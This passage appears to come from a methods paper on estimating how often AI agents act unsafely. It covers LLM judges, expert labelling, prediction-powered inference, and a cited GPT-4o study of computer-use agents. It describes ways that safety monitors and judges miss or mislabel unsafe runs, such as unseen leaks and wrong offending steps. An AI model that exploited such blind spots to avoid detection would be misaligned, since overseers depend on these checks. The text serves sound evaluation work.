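All these methods correct an average but leave the individual labels unchanged. In the recommender audit, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. The false positives offset half of the false negatives, so the errors changed the overall rate by only 4 points. But all 24 labels were still wrong, and a monitor trained on them would learn from the errors.

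No formula or weight can correct for a kind of run that had no chance of being selected for the expert sample. For example, if experts read only runs that users complained about, they will rarely see a leak that the user never noticed.

Expert errors carry over into the estimate. Suppose 1% of runs are unsafe, but the expert also labels 2% of the safe ones unsafe. Prediction-powered inference will then give an estimate of about 3%, and more expert labels will only narrow the interval around that figure. When experts disagree with each other, there may be no single true rate to estimate. Lee and colleagues assume that a project has resolved such disagreements beforehand, and Martinon and colleagues list handling them as future work for their software. A project can at least calculate a separate estimate for each expert, or for a strict and a lenient standard, and report the range.

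If neither labeller can see a fault, such as a wrong entry in the address book, their labels won't disagree and the methods in this section won't correct the error. If 2% of runs contain a leak caused by such a fault, every one of these methods will underestimate the unsafe rate by two percentage points.

Expert verdicts on whole runs also can't validate step labels. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge the runs of computer-use agents and to give a verdict, the offending step and an explanation for each run. The paper compares GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human experts on 250 tasks for two agents. That comparison can show how often GPT-4o wrongly calls a run unsafe, but a judge could match the experts on every verdict and still name the wrong step in 40% of unsafe runs. To measure that error, experts would have to mark the offending step themselves in a random sample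 of the unsafe runs.
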